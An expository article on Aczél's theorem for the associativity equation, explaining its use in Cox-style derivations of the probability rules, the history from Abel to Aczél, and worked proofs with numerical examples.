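# Aczél's theorem on the associativity equation and its use in deriving the rules of probability

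## What the theorem says and what it is used for

Aczél's theorem is a result about functional equations, which are equations whose unknown is a function. It shows that a wide class of operations that combine two real numbers into a third are ordinary addition on a rescaled axis. The theorem interests philosophers and statisticians because it bears on why the numbers people use to express how strongly they believe things should follow the rules of probability and not some other arithmetic.

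Two rules make up the arithmetic of probability. Write p(A|X) for the probability of a proposition A given information X, and "B, X" for that information together with the further fact that B is true. The product rule is

p(A and B | X) = p(A | B, X) × p(B | X)

and the sum rule is

p(A | X) + p(not A | X) = 1.

Suppose an urn holds three red balls and two white ones, and someone draws two balls without putting the first one back. The first ball is red with probability 3/5. If it is red, two of the remaining four balls are red, so the second is red with probability 1/2. By the product rule, both are red with probability 3/10, and by the sum rule, the first ball is white with probability 2/5. These two rules also give the probability of "A or B", because "A or B" means the same as "not (not A and not B)".

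For the urn, we can find the probability by counting: there are 20 ways to draw two balls in order, and in 6 of them both are red. For most beliefs there is nothing to count. The physicist R. T. Cox (1961), in *The Algebra of Probable Inference*, gives the example of Sir John Maundeville, who wrote in his *Travels* that Noah's Ark was still visible on Mount Ararat. To accept this on Maundeville's testimony, a reader must find it credible that he wrote from memory and not from imagination, that his memory was sound, and that he or his informants had really seen the Ark. Each doubt lowers the credibility of the whole claim, but we still need a formula for combining the three credibilities. We could multiply them or take the smallest. Taking the smallest gives 1/2 for the urn, when the correct answer is 3/10, but that shows only that this formula fails for frequencies. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing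 a logic of plausible inference*, states the statistician's objection by asking why rules for relative frequencies should suit degrees of plausibility at all.

Cox represented the plausibility of A given X by a real number, (A|X), and assumed at first only that a higher number means "more credible". He then required the numbers to agree with ordinary logic and worked out which rules could meet that requirement. The result, which has several versions, is called Cox's theorem. It states that, under certain conditions, plausibilities are isomorphic to probability, meaning that a single rescaling converts all of them into numbers that obey the product and sum rules. In the modern proofs, Aczél's theorem is the step that produces this rescaling.

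### Operations and scales

A functional equation is an equation whose unknown is a function. For example, the logarithm solves the functional equation L(xy) = L(x) + L(y). An interval is an unbroken stretch of the number line. In the notation (0, 1], the round bracket excludes 0 and the square bracket includes 1. A function is continuous if a small enough change in its input makes only a small change in its output. Squaring is continuous, but rounding to the nearest whole number is not, because the result jumps when, for example, the input passes 2.5.

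An operation on an interval takes two numbers from the interval and returns a number in it. It is strictly increasing if raising either argument always raises the result. Addition has this property, but taking the smaller of two numbers does not, because the smaller of 0.3 and 0.8 is 0.3, and so is the smaller of 0.3 and 0.9. An operation is associative if the grouping makes no difference, as in (2 + 3) + 4 = 2 + (3 + 4). Averaging is not associative. The average of 0 and 4 is 2, and averaging that with 8 gives 5, but the average of 4 and 8 is 6, and averaging 0 with that gives 3.

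Rescaling means replacing every number by a strictly increasing function of it, which keeps the order and changes the values. Cox's example is a stairway. A builder can measure its pitch as an angle in degrees or as the height of a step divided by its width, and the stairs are equally steep either way. Degrees of belief can also be measured on different scales. Certainty is 10 on the scale used in "three chances in ten" and 100 on the scale used in "95 per cent certain". On the percentage scale the urn calculation is 60 × 50 / 100 = 30, so even the form of the product rule depends on the scale. Cox wanted principles that hold on every scale, and compared them to Carnot's principle in thermodynamics, which holds on any temperature scale.

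The logarithm is the most important rescaling here because it turns multiplication into addition. For example, the natural logarithms of 0.6 and 0.5 are about −0.511 and −0.693, and they add up to about −1.204, the logarithm of the product 0.3. Multiplying positive numbers is therefore the same operation as adding on a logarithmic scale, and the exponential function converts the result back to the original scale.

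By Aczél's theorem this is the general case. If an operation F on an interval is continuous, strictly increasing and associative, then (given a condition on the ends of the interval) there is a continuous, strictly monotonic function g, the generator, such that

g(F(x,y)) = g(x) + g(y).

Compound growth is an example. A price that rises by 10 per cent and then by 20 per cent has risen by 32 per cent, because growth rates combine by F(x,y) = x + y + xy. The generator is log(1 + x), so here log 1.1 + log 1.2 = log 1.32. Averaging is continuous and strictly increasing, but it has no generator because it is not associative, and any operation that is addition on another scale must be. The theorem also implies that F(x,y) = F(y,x), because g(x) + g(y) = g(y) + g(x), although the theorem does not assume this symmetry.

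### From "and" to probability

The argument from logic to probability has five steps.

1. Begin with the logic of "and". To judge whether A and B are both true, one can first judge B, and then judge A on the supposition that B is true. So suppose that these two plausibilities fix the plausibility of the conjunction, through some conjunction function F: (A and B|X) = F((A|B,X), (B|X)).

2. Find an equation for F. "A and B and C" splits as "(A and B) and C" and also as "A and (B and C)". The two have the same meaning and so must have the same plausibility, and working out both with F leads to F(F(x,y),z) = F(x,F(y,z)), the associativity equation. At this point F is still unknown.

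3. Solve the equation by rescaling. Let b be the plausibility of a certain falsehood and t that of a certain truth. If F is continuous, and strictly increasing on the scale (b, t], Aczél's theorem supplies an increasing generator g. The scale leaves out b because strict increase breaks down there: a conjunction with an impossible part stays impossible, however credible the other part becomes.

4. Read off the product rule. Put w = exp(g). The exponential turns sums into products, so w(A and B|X) = w(A|B,X) × w(B|X). Certainty must have w = 1, because joining a certain truth to B leaves the plausibility of B as it was.

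5. Get the sum rule from negation. Suppose that the plausibility of A fixes that of "not A", through a negation function S that falls as its argument rises. S has to return the original value when applied twice, since "not not A" is A, and it has to fit the product rule. The physicist E. T. Jaynes (1994), in *The Quantitative Rules*, derives from this that w(A|X)^m + w(not A|X)^m = 1 for some positive number m. Raising everything to the power m does the product rule no harm, so p = w^m obeys both rules.

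The fifth step is needed because the product rule alone doesn't fully determine the scale. If we square all the probabilities in the urn example, the product rule still holds, since 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09, which is the square of 0.3. But the sum rule fails, because the values for a red and a white first ball, 0.36 and 0.16, add up to 0.52 instead of 1. Cox noticed that any power of a probability satisfies the product rule as well as the probability does, and used the negation rule to remove this freedom.

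Odds are a good test of what the conclusion covers. The odds on an event are its probability divided by the probability that it fails, so in the urn example the odds are 3/2 for a red first ball, 1 for a red second ball after a red first, and 3/7 for two red balls. The conjunction function for odds turns out to be F(x,y) = xy/(1 + x + y), and with x = 1 and y = 3/2 it does give 3/7. Few people who met this formula cold would recognise the product rule in it. But it is associative, and the rescaling x/(1 + x) turns it into plain multiplication. Someone who reasons in odds therefore follows the rules of probability in other units. (Odds run off to infinity at certainty. Van Horn asks for a finite top value, and points out that a function such as the arctangent squeezes an unbounded scale into a bounded one.)

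Rescaling cannot turn the weakest-link formula, which takes the minimum of two plausibilities, into multiplication. A strictly increasing rescaling preserves order, so the smaller of two plausibilities remains the smaller on every scale. Taking the minimum is continuous and associative, so the theorem excludes it only by requiring strict increase. Anyone who favours the weakest-link formula will want to know why plausibilities must meet that condition.

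### Abel, Cox and Aczél

The associativity equation is much older than its use in probability. In 1826 the Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel published *Untersuchung der Functionen zweier unabhängig veränderlichen Größen x und y* in the first volume of Crelle's Journal. He looked for the functions f that make f(z, f(x,y)) symmetric in x, y and z, meaning that its value stays the same when the three are reordered. Houzel (2004), in *The Work of Niels Henrik Abel*, explains that this amounts to requiring f to be both associative and commutative, where commutative means that f(x,y) = f(y,x). Three years earlier Abel had treated equations like that of the logarithm, where the operation is known and one looks for the function that turns it into addition, but in the 1826 paper the operation was unknown too.

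Abel differentiated the equation with respect to each of the three variables and multiplied the results together. It follows that the ratio of the two partial derivatives of f is a function of x divided by the same function of y, and integration then gives Ψ(f(x,y)) = Ψ(x) + Ψ(y) for some function Ψ. This is the conclusion of Aczél's theorem, with Ψ as the generator, but Abel's premises are stronger. He needed derivatives, and he assumed commutativity, which in Aczél's theorem is a consequence of the premises.

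Cox derived the equation from logic in *Probability, Frequency, and Reasonable Expectation* (*American Journal of Physics*, 1946), using the two ways of grouping three propositions, and solved it by calculus. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern summarises Cox's result in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* (1999): if F is associative and has continuous second derivatives, there are a function f and a constant C with C f(F(x,y)) = f(x) f(y). If certainty has the value 1, the constant drops out, and f is the w of the fourth step above. Van Horn found a further condition in the appendix to Cox's article, where Cox assumes without comment that F is strictly increasing in both arguments or strictly decreasing in both. Cox gave a calculus derivation again in his 1961 book, where a note to the equation refers to Abel.

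None of this relied on Aczél's theorem, which did not yet exist in 1946. The Hungarian mathematician János Aczél (1948) solved the equation without derivatives, assuming only continuity and strict increase, in *Sur les opérations définies pour nombres réels*, a six-page paper in the bulletin of the French mathematical society. His 1966 book *Lectures on Functional Equations and Their Applications* gives a general treatment. Jaynes, who calls the book monumental, reports that it lists 98 works on the associativity equation and that the proof fills eleven pages.

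The older argument stayed in use partly because that proof is long. Jaynes credits Aczél with the general solution but prints Cox's shorter proof, which assumes differentiability, in his chapter on the rules that a consistently reasoning robot would have to follow. The chapter is part of *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003), which did much to spread the argument. Jaynes thought the extra assumption harmless, and wrote that he would have rejected the whole theory as an offence against common sense if the equations had led to non-differentiable functions. Van Horn instead cites Aczél's theorem at the step where Cox differentiated, and the product rule follows in a few lines.

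Replacing differentiability with continuity seems a real improvement for an argument that is supposed to start from what any reasonable person would grant. Halpern counts differentiability as a reasonable technical restriction, though perhaps a less compelling one than continuity. Van Horn defends continuity by appeal to ordinary judgement, since it would be strange for the plausibility of "A and B" to jump when B becomes only slightly more plausible. It is hard to think of a similar argument about the second derivative of a degree of belief. The change does not help with the second step, however, which needs the equation to hold across the whole scale. Halpern doubts that a finite set of propositions supplies enough plausibilities to ensure this.

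## Getting the equation from the logic of "and"

The arguments over the associativity equation have been about one of its two premises, the conjunction function F, and particularly about which plausibilities F should take as its inputs. Nobody disputes the other premise, that "A and B and C" means the same however we group it.

### Which plausibilities F may use

Given information X, there are four obvious candidates for the quantities that determine the plausibility of "A and B": (A|X), (B|X), (A|B,X) and (B|A,X). The product rule uses (A|B,X) and (B|X), but we can't assume it here because the argument is meant to derive it. In *Rational Descriptions, Decisions and Designs* (1969), the engineer Myron Tribus listed the possible combinations and tried to narrow them down by testing each on extreme cases where common sense already gives the answer.

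Van Horn redid this work more cautiously. Four plausibilities can form 15 combinations, counting single ones. Since "A and B" is the same as "B and A", a combination and its mirror image stand or fall together, which leaves nine. Five of the nine fail:

- (A|X) alone. Let A be a tautology, a statement that is true whatever the facts, such as "it will rain or it will not". Then (A|X) = t, and "A and B" is exactly as plausible as B. So F(t) would have to equal (B|X) for every B, but F(t) is a single number.
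- (A|B,X) alone. Let A and B be the same proposition. A is certain once we are given A, so F(t) would have to equal (A|X) for every A.
- (A|X) with (A|B,X). Let A be a tautology again. Both inputs are t, and F(t,t) would have to equal (B|X) for every B.
- (A|B,X) with (B|A,X). Let A and B be the same proposition again. Both inputs are t, and F(t,t) would have to equal (A|X) for every A.
- (A|X) with (B|X). This one fails when B is the negation of A, by a slightly longer argument.

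*Quantifying Rational Belief* (Caticha, 2009) gives a good example for the third of these. Let A be "it is big" and B be "it is big and green". Then "A and B" is just B, and A is certain given B. The rule would have to give the plausibility of "big and green" from the plausibility of "big" and a certainty, neither of which involves green.

The last candidate fails because it combines two plausibilities without accounting for how A and B bear on each other. Jaynes (1996) illustrates this in a draft of *Probability Theory*. It is quite plausible that the next person you meet has blue eyes, and quite plausible that they have black hair, and the two together are reasonably plausible. It is also quite plausible that the person's left eye is blue, and quite plausible that the right eye is brown, but the two together are extremely implausible. If the separate plausibilities match in the two cases,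 the rule has to give both conjunctions the same value.

Van Horn derives a contradiction from this. Let A be "the coin lands heads" for a fair coin, and let h be its plausibility, which is also the plausibility of "not heads". If B is the same proposition as A, then "A and B" is just A, so F(h,h) = h. If B is "not heads", then "A and B" is impossible, so F(h,h) = b. These can't both hold, because h is greater than b.

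The rule still fails if no proposition is ever exactly as plausible as its negation, provided that F and the negation function S are continuous and that plausibilities occur arbitrarily close to every point of the scale. S falls from t to b as its argument rises from b to t, so there is some point h where S(h) = h, and the same contradiction arises there. The rule also has absurd consequences at other points on the scale. Suppose that rain tomorrow has plausibility x, and that a randomly chosen digit being 7, 8 or 9 is as plausible as no rain, S(x). Rain and no rain can't both happen, so F(x,S(x)) = b, and the rule implies that rain and a high digit can't occur together.

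Caticha rules out this candidate more quickly by arguing that mutually exclusive propositions can have any pair of plausibilities, so F would have to equal b everywhere. This premise is too strong, because two mutually exclusive propositions can't both be nearly certain. Van Horn's two cases rule out the candidate without it.

### The candidates that survive

Four combinations are left: (A|B,X) with (B|X); those two with (A|X) added; those two with (B|A,X) added; and all four together. According to Jaynes, Tribus had found that only the first and its mirror image avoid violating common sense. Van Horn does not accept this. Tribus had objected to the two combinations containing (B|X), (A|B,X) and (B|A,X) because they unavoidably require plausibilities given contradictory information. Van Horn sees no difficulty, since one can pick a value for such cases. There is even a good argument for picking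 t, because anything follows from a contradiction. Tribus left the remaining combination, (A|B,X) with (B|X) and (A|X), as an exercise for the student.

Van Horn therefore admits that there is "no completely compelling reason" for choosing any of the four. The case for (A|B,X) with (B|X) is that many people find it intuitive, that any choice needs at least these two, and that the simpler option is better, all else being equal.

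Jaynes justifies the intuition by considering a robot that has to decide whether "A and B" is true. It can first decide whether B is true, using (B|X). If B is false, so is the conjunction, and the robot doesn't need (A|not B,X). If B is true, the robot still has to decide whether A is true, now accepting B as a fact, so it uses (A|B,X). It never needs (A|X), or the opinions it would have held without the information X, just as a robot that knows the earth is round can ignore what it would have thought about cosmology if it didn't.

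This convincingly explains how to settle whether a conjunction is true, but it is less clear that it determines how plausible the conjunction is before anyone has decided whether A or B is true. The three larger combinations include the smallest as a special case, since a function of three plausibilities can ignore one of them. Someone who rejects the usual choice must therefore think that two conjunctions could agree in both (B|X) and (A|B,X) and still differ in plausibility. Jaynes's robot makes that hard to believe but doesn't prove it impossible. The philosopher J. D. Norton, whom Caticha quotes, thinks the usual choice would be uncontroversial only for someone "who already believes that plausibilities are probabilities".

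Caticha (2008), in *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics*, called it "self-evident" that one can analyse a conjunction in stages, but the 2009 paper instead starts from all four plausibilities and tries to eliminate the larger combinations by regrouping. For the combination (A|X), (B|X) and (A|B,X), we can work out "A and B and C" in two ways. (A|B,X) appears in the calculation if we group A with B first, but not if we group B with C first, so changing (A|B,X) alone must leave the result unchanged. Either F ignores its third input, which takes us back to (A|X) with (B|X), or it ignores its first, which leaves the usual choice, (B|X) with (A|B,X).

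The argument requires F to be smooth and the plausibilities to vary independently. The second assumption is reasonable for three inputs but doubtful for all four. In ordinary probability, any three normally determine the fourth, because p(A|B,X) × p(B|X) and p(B|A,X) × p(A|X) both equal the probability of "A and B". Caticha's elimination of the four-input case therefore assumes that the plausibilities can vary in a way that probabilities normally can't.

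Any elimination of this kind also covers only combinations of four numbers. It does not rule out the possibility that the plausibility of a conjunction depends on what A and B are about, with one rule for medicine and another for horse races. Caticha excludes this by design, since the aim is a single scheme for every subject. That seems a reasonable aim, but it is a requirement placed on the theory and does not follow from the logic of "and".

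### Two ways of grouping three propositions

From here on, (A and B|X) = F((A|B,X), (B|X)), where F is otherwise unknown. Because "A and B" is logically the same as "B and A", F((A|B,X), (B|X)) must equal F((B|A,X), (A|X)). Caticha's lectures note that this constraint does not yet help to determine F, but that the constraint from three propositions does.

Take three propositions A, B and C, and write

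x = (A|B,C,X), y = (B|C,X), z = (C|X).

So z is the plausibility of C on the original information, y is that of B once C is known, and x is that of A once both are known. First treat "B and C" as a single proposition:

(A and (B and C)|X) = F((A|(B and C),X), (B and C|X))

= F((A|B,C,X), F((B|C,X), (C|X)))

= F(x, F(y,z)).

The first line is the rule for "and", with "B and C" in place of B. The second line uses the rule again on "B and C", along with the fact that learning "B and C" is the same as learning B and learning C.

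Now treat "A and B" as a single proposition:

((A and B) and C|X) = F((A and B|C,X), (C|X))

= F(F((A|B,C,X), (B|C,X)), (C|X))

= F(F(x,y), z).

The second line applies the rule to "A and B" when C is already known. This step requires F to be the same function whatever information we start from. If learning C changed the rule, the inner and outer F would be different functions and the derivation could not continue.

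The two propositions are equivalent, so they have the same plausibility, and

F(F(x,y), z) = F(x, F(y,z)).

According to Jaynes, the most primitive axiom of plausible reasoning is that equivalent propositions are equally plausible, even when discovering the equivalence takes immense mathematical labour. This is a demanding standard for people, but the derivation needs it only for "(A and B) and C" and "A and (B and C)", which are obviously equivalent.

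### Three hearts from a deck

Suppose you draw three cards without replacement from a shuffled 52-card deck. Let C be "the first card is a heart", B "the second is a heart" and A "the third is a heart". On the probability scale, the plausibility of C is z = 13/52 = 1/4, that of B given C is y = 12/51 = 4/17, and that of A given B and C is x = 11/50.

If we group B with C, the probability that the first two cards are hearts is 4/17 × 1/4 = 1/17, and the probability that all three are hearts is 11/50 × 1/17 = 11/850. If we group A with B, the probability that the second and third cards are hearts, given a heart on the first draw, is 11/50 × 4/17 = 22/425. Multiplying by 1/4, the probability that the first card is a heart, gives 11/850 again, or about 1.3 per cent.

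Multiplication is clearly associative. This is less obvious for the rule on the odds scale, F(x,y) = xy/(1 + x + y). With x = 11/39, y = 4/13 and z = 1/3, grouping B with C first gives 1/16 and then 11/839. Grouping A with B first gives 22/403 and then 11/839 again, which is the odds for a probability of 11/850.

Many reasonable-looking rules fail the test. Suppose someone thinks multiplication gives values that are too low for long conjunctions and the weakest-link formula gives values that are too high, so they average the two: F(x,y) = (xy + min(x,y))/2. This rule is continuous and strictly increasing on the scale from 0 to 1, and it gives 0 when either part is impossible. But it isn't associative, even though multiplication and the weakest-link formula each are. For the three hearts, it gives about 0.090 if we group B with C and about 0.085 if we group A with B.

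### Which numbers the equation covers

The derivation proves the equation at (x,y,z) only when there are propositions A, B, C and X that give the plausibilities x, y and z. Halpern makes this point with four events, each contained in the one before. In the card example, the events are the set of all draws, the draws with a heart first, the draws with hearts first and second, and the draws with three hearts. The three plausibilities are those of each later event given the one before it.

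One roll of a fair die shows the gap. To get the triple (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), we need a set of faces that we can halve three times, which takes at least eight faces, and a die has six. We can halve a set of four faces twice, so F(1/2,1/2) = 1/4 on the probability scale. But the associativity equation for this triple also involves F(1/4,1/2) and F(1/2,1/4), and no propositions about the roll involve either value. The die therefore puts no constraint on these two values, and they need not be equal.

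Dupré and Tipler write in *The Cox Theorem* that the two groupings "almost" lead to the conclusion that F is associative. Cox completed the argument by assuming that F is universal, so that the equation holds for all values. The modern proofs complete it using the density condition and the continuity of F.

### Joining a proposition to a certainty

The same method gives the value of F when one input is t. Let T be a tautology and let x = (A|X). The proposition "T and A" is equivalent to A, and T is certain whatever else we know, so

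x = (T and A|X) = F((T|A,X), (A|X)) = F(t,x).

Taking the two in the other order,

x = (A and T|X) = F((A|T,X), (T|X)) = F(x,t).

The second calculation also assumes that (A|T,X) = (A|X), meaning that learning a tautology doesn't change any opinion. So t is an identity element for F, as 1 is for multiplication.

If raising one input never lowers the result, F(x,y) can't exceed F(x,t) = x or F(t,y) = y. A conjunction is therefore never more plausible than the less plausible of its two inputs. The weakest-link formula, F(x,y) = min(x,y), always gives the highest value these conditions allow.

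## Solving the equation: Aczél's theorem and its proof

The logic of "and" requires the unknown function F to be associative and to have t as its identity. Ordinary multiplication on the scale from 0 to 1 meets both requirements, and so does the weakest-link formula. If F must also be continuous and strictly increasing, Aczél's theorem gives every possible F in a single formula.

### The exact statement

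Let I be an interval of positive length, with or without its endpoints, and let F be an operation on I, so that F(x,y) is in I whenever x and y are. Then F is continuous, strictly increasing and associative if and only if there is a continuous, strictly monotonic function g on I with

F(x,y) = g⁻¹(g(x) + g(y)) for all x and y in I.

A strictly monotonic function either always rises or always falls. It never takes the same value at two points, so each value of g leads back to a single point of I, and g⁻¹ is the function that makes this return trip. To apply F, we rescale both numbers with g, add them, and scale the sum back. The formula is the same as g(F(x,y)) = g(x) + g(y), with a condition that Kiss (2026), in *On noncontinuous bisymmetric strictly monotone operations*, makes explicit: the sum of two values of g must always be a value of g too. (Kiss also constructs an associative, strictly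 increasing operation that is not continuous, so we can't leave continuity out.)

It is easy to show that every F of this form meets the conditions. Both g(F(F(x,y),z)) and g(F(x,F(y,z))) equal g(x) + g(y) + g(z), so F is associative. F is strictly increasing even if g is decreasing, because g⁻¹ is then decreasing too and the two reversals cancel. The hard part is to show that no other F meets the conditions.

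Some versions of the theorem start from a condition that looks weaker than strict increase. In *Associativity equation revisited*, Candeal, De Miguel and colleagues (1997) require only that F be cancellative, meaning that F(x,z) = F(y,z) only if x = y, and likewise on the other side. For plausibilities, this means that if "A and C" is as plausible as "B and C", and C is not impossible, then A and B are equally plausible given C. Marley and Ng report that Aczél called the same condition "reducible on both sides" in his 1966 book.

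For a continuous, associative F the two conditions are equivalent. Couceiro and Marichal (2011) explain why in *Aczélian n-ary Semigroups*. With the second argument fixed, F is a continuous function of the first that never repeats a value, so it must always rise or always fall. If it fell, F(F(x,y),z) would rise with x, because we apply a falling function twice, but F(x,F(y,z)) would fall with x, because we apply it once. These two expressions are equal by associativity, so F can't fall. The same reasoning applies to the second argument.

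The interval must be open on at least one side, where a side that extends to infinity counts as open. For any nonzero value s of g, the multiples 2s, 3s, 4s and so on are also values of g, because sums of values are values. So g is unbounded, whereas a continuous function on a closed, bounded interval such as [0, 1] is bounded. Marichal (1998), in *On the Associativity Functional Equation*, therefore states the theorem for intervals that are open on one side. The plausibility scale (b, t] qualifies because it leaves out b.

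According to Couceiro and Marichal, the values of g fill either the whole number line or a half-line that starts at zero, or some distance from it, and extends away from zero. On (b, t], with g increasing, g therefore runs from minus infinity up to g(t), which can be zero or negative, but not positive. The operation F(x,y) = xy/2 on (0, 1] is an example of the negative case. It is continuous, strictly increasing and associative, and its generator log(x/2) has a top value of −log 2. But F(1,1) = 1/2, so two certainties would combine into something less than certain. Aczél's theorem allows this rule, but the logic of "and" excludes it because t has to be an identity for F, and Marichal shows that the identity is exactly the point where g is zero.

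### The proof on a plausibility scale

We consider the case that the argument about plausibility needs, where I is the scale (b, t] and F(x,t) = F(t,x) = x. We write x∘y for F(x,y), so the associativity equation becomes (x∘y)∘z = x∘(y∘z).

It helps to follow the proof with numbers. Let

x∘y = xy/(x + y − xy)

on the scale (0, 1]. This operation is continuous and strictly increasing, and it has 1 as its identity. It is also associative, though the formula doesn't make that obvious. For the numbers 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, combining the first two gives 2/5 and combining the last two gives 6/11, and both routes end at 6/17.

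If y is below t, then x∘y is below x, because x∘t = x and F is strictly increasing. Joining on a further uncertain proposition always lowers the plausibility. Now write x^2 for x∘x, x^3 for x^2∘x, and so on, with x^0 = t. Because F is associative, the grouping makes no difference, and so these powers obey the usual laws:

x^m ∘ x^n = x^(m+n) and (x^m)^n = x^(mn).

Because F is strictly increasing and continuous, x^n is a strictly increasing and continuous function of x.

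Fix any c strictly between b and t. The powers c, c^2, c^3 and so on eventually fall below every level above b. Otherwise, since each power is lower than the last, they would approach some limit L above b, which would be a point on the scale. By continuity, c^n∘c would approach L∘c. But c^n∘c is c^(n+1), which also approaches L. So L∘c = L = L∘t, and cancellation gives c = t, contrary to our choice of c. The same argument applies to every point strictly between b and t. In the numerical example with c = 1/2, c^n = 1/(n+1), so the powers are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

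Next we show that every point x on the scale has exactly one nth root for each whole number n, meaning one y with y^n = x. At y = t the power y^n equals t, which is at least x, and at y = x it equals x^n, which is at most x. Since y^n changes continuously, the intermediate value theorem gives a root between these two points. The root is unique because y^n is strictly increasing in y. The scale must be an unbroken interval, since otherwise the root might fall into a gap. We write c^(1/n) for the nth root of c. In the example the square root of 1/2 is 2/3, since (4/9)/(8/9) = 1/2, and in general c^(1/n) = n/(n+1). The rest of the proof applies the associativity equation to c^(1/n) for every n, so it isn't enough for the equation to hold at the plausibilities of a few propositions.

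We can now define fractional powers by letting c^(m/n) be the mth power of c^(1/n). For this to make sense, 1/2 and 2/4 must lead to the same point. Take two fractions m/n and p/q, and let d be the root c^(1/(nq)). Then d^q is an nth root of c, because its nth power is d^(nq) = c, and there is only one such root, so d^q = c^(1/n). Therefore c^(m/n) = d^(mq), and in the same way c^(p/q) = d^(pn). If the fractions are equal, then mq = pn, and the two powers are the same point. In every case

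c^(m/n) ∘ c^(p/q) = d^(mq) ∘ d^(pn) = d^(mq+pn) = c^(m/n + p/q),

so fractional exponents add. A larger exponent gives a lower point, because raising the exponent means combining with a further power of c that is below t. In the example c^(m/n) = n/(m+n).

These fractional powers might still miss an interval of the scale. To rule that out, we first show that the roots c^(1/n) approach t as n grows. The roots increase with n. If they all stayed at or below some level L < t, then c, the nth power of c^(1/n), would be at most L^n for every n. This is impossible, because the powers of L eventually fall below every level, including c.

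Take any two points u < v on the scale, and suppose that no fractional power of c lies strictly between them. For each n, consider the first entry in the list c^(1/n), c^(2/n), c^(3/n), ... that is at or below u. The entry before it (or t, if there is none) is above u, so it must be at or above v. Combining that earlier entry with c^(1/n) gives a value at or below u, so v∘c^(1/n) is also at most u. This holds for every n. As n grows, c^(1/n) approaches t, and by continuity v∘c^(1/n) approaches v∘t = v. So v is at most u, which contradicts u < v.

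With no gaps left, every point on the scale has an exponent. For a given x, the fractions r ≥ 0 with c^r above x are all smaller than the remaining fractions, and a single real number E(x) separates the two groups. If x is a fractional power c^r, then E(x) = r, and E(t) = 0.

Exponents add for all points, not only for the fractional powers. This is clear if x or y is t, so suppose that both are lower. Let r and s be fractions a little below E(x) and E(y). Then c^r > x and c^s > y, and since F is strictly increasing, c^(r+s) = c^r∘c^s > x∘y. So E(x∘y) is at least r + s. If we choose r and s a little above E(x) and E(y) instead, the inequalities turn round, and E(x∘y) is at most r + s. We can choose r and s as close to E(x) and E(y) as we like, so

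E(x∘y) = E(x) + E(y).

E is strictly decreasing, because between any two points there are two different fractional powers of c, whose exponents separate the exponents of the points. E is also continuous, because a decreasing function can be discontinuous only by skipping an interval of values, and E takes every positive fraction as a value.

Finally, let g(x) = −E(x). Then g is continuous and strictly increasing, and g(F(x,y)) = g(x) + g(y). It satisfies g(t) = 0 and g(c) = −1, and g(x) tends to −∞ as x approaches b.

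In the example, c^r = 1/(1+r), so the exponent of x is 1/x − 1 and the generator is

g(x) = 1 − 1/x.

Taking the reciprocal of the formula for x∘y confirms it, since 1/(x∘y) = 1/x + 1/y − 1. For 1/2 combined with 1/2, the formula gives (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3, and the generator gives −1 − 1 = −2, which is g(1/3). The three numbers we grouped in two ways have exponents 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which add up to 11/6, the exponent of 6/17.

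The corresponding rescaling, w(x) = exp(1 − 1/x), turns this operation into multiplication. For instance, w(1/2) = exp(−1), about 0.368, and its square is about 0.135, which is w(1/3). Whether w(x) is a probability also depends on how the user of this scale treats negation.

### Uniqueness and commutativity

The choice of c was arbitrary, and a different choice gives a different generator. With c = 1/3 in the example, every exponent is half as large, because 1/3 now has exponent 1 instead of 2. Changing c rescales every exponent by the same factor, just as switching from feet to yards rescales every length.

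The generator g is unique up to a nonzero constant factor. Let h be any other generator for the same F. Since h turns combination into addition, n × h(c^(1/n)) = h(c), and so h(c^r) = r × h(c) for every fraction r. But g(c^r) = −r, so h is a constant multiple of g at every fractional power of c. These powers are dense and both functions are continuous, so h is the same multiple of g everywhere. The constant can't be zero, since h is strictly monotonic. Conversely, any nonzero multiple of g is a generator. Adding a nonzero constant to g doesn't give a generator, because it changes g(F(x,y)) by the constant but g(x) + g(y) by twice the constant.

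Candeal and colleagues prove the same uniqueness without using roots. They fix a point x₀ and approximate the ratio of g(x) to g(x₀) by fractions p/q. Comparing the ratio with p/q amounts to comparing q copies of x with p copies of x₀. The operation F determines the result, so it is the same for every generator.

Multiplying g by a constant raises w = exp(g) to that power, so the product rule fixes the scale except for the choice of power that Cox noticed.

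The theorem also implies that F is commutative, so swapping its two arguments doesn't change its value. For example, if B has plausibility 0.8, and A has plausibility 0.3 once B is known, then "A and B" is exactly as plausible as it would be with 0.3 for B and 0.8 for A given B. This is different from the fact that "A and B" means the same as "B and A", which relates two pairs of plausibilities (B with A given B, and A with B given A) that may be four different numbers.

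The proof gets commutativity by using powers of a single point c. Both c^r∘c^s and c^s∘c^r equal c^(r+s), and since x∘y and y∘x are squeezed between the same powers of c, they must be equal. Associativity alone isn't enough, since matrix multiplication is associative but not commutative.

Couceiro and Marichal extend the theorem to operations on three or more numbers, but they have to assume that the order of the numbers doesn't matter, which the two-number case doesn't require. Their example of why the assumption is needed is x − y + z, which is continuous, cancellative and associative in the three-place sense. It equals x when all three numbers are x, so a generator g would have to satisfy g(x) = 3g(x) for every x, and only the zero function does.

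### The proof by Craigen and Páles

The proof above depends on roots, which don't exist on some intervals. Ordinary addition is an operation on the numbers greater than 1, for example, but this interval has no identity, and no number in it gives 1.5 when added to itself. In their seven-page paper *The associativity equation revisited*, Craigen and Páles (1989) gave a proof that works for every interval the theorem covers. According to Candeal and colleagues, Aczél constructed the exponential function, while Craigen and Páles constructed the logarithm. That is, Aczél built the function that takes exponents to points of the interval, and Craigen and Páles assigned an exponent to each point directly. The proof above begins in Aczél's way, with the fractional powers of c, and then reads off the exponents.

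We can measure x in units of c without dividing c into parts, by counting how many copies of x match how many copies of c. Two copies of 3 add up to the same as three copies of 2, so 3 is one and a half times 2, even if 1 and 0.5 are not available. For operations in which combining raises the result, Kobayashi, Takahasi and Tsukada (2014), in *Continuous semigroup structures on ℝ*, write this measure as the greatest lower bound of the fractions m/n for which n copies of x come to no more than m copies of c. They trace the formula to Otto Hölder, who published on the axioms of quantity in 1901.

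This simple count fails if the interval contains points on both sides of the identity. For example, take ordinary addition on the entire real line, with c = 1 and x = −3. Any number of copies of −3 comes to less than any number of copies of 1, so every fraction meets the condition, and the formula gives 0 instead of −3. Couceiro and Marichal, who follow the steps of Craigen and Páles, avoid this by adding copies of c to both sides. They take the greatest lower bound of the fractions (p − q)/k for which p copies of c come to more than k copies of x and q copies of c combined. For x = −3 the condition is p > −3k + q, or (p − q)/k > −3, so the greatest lower bound is −3.

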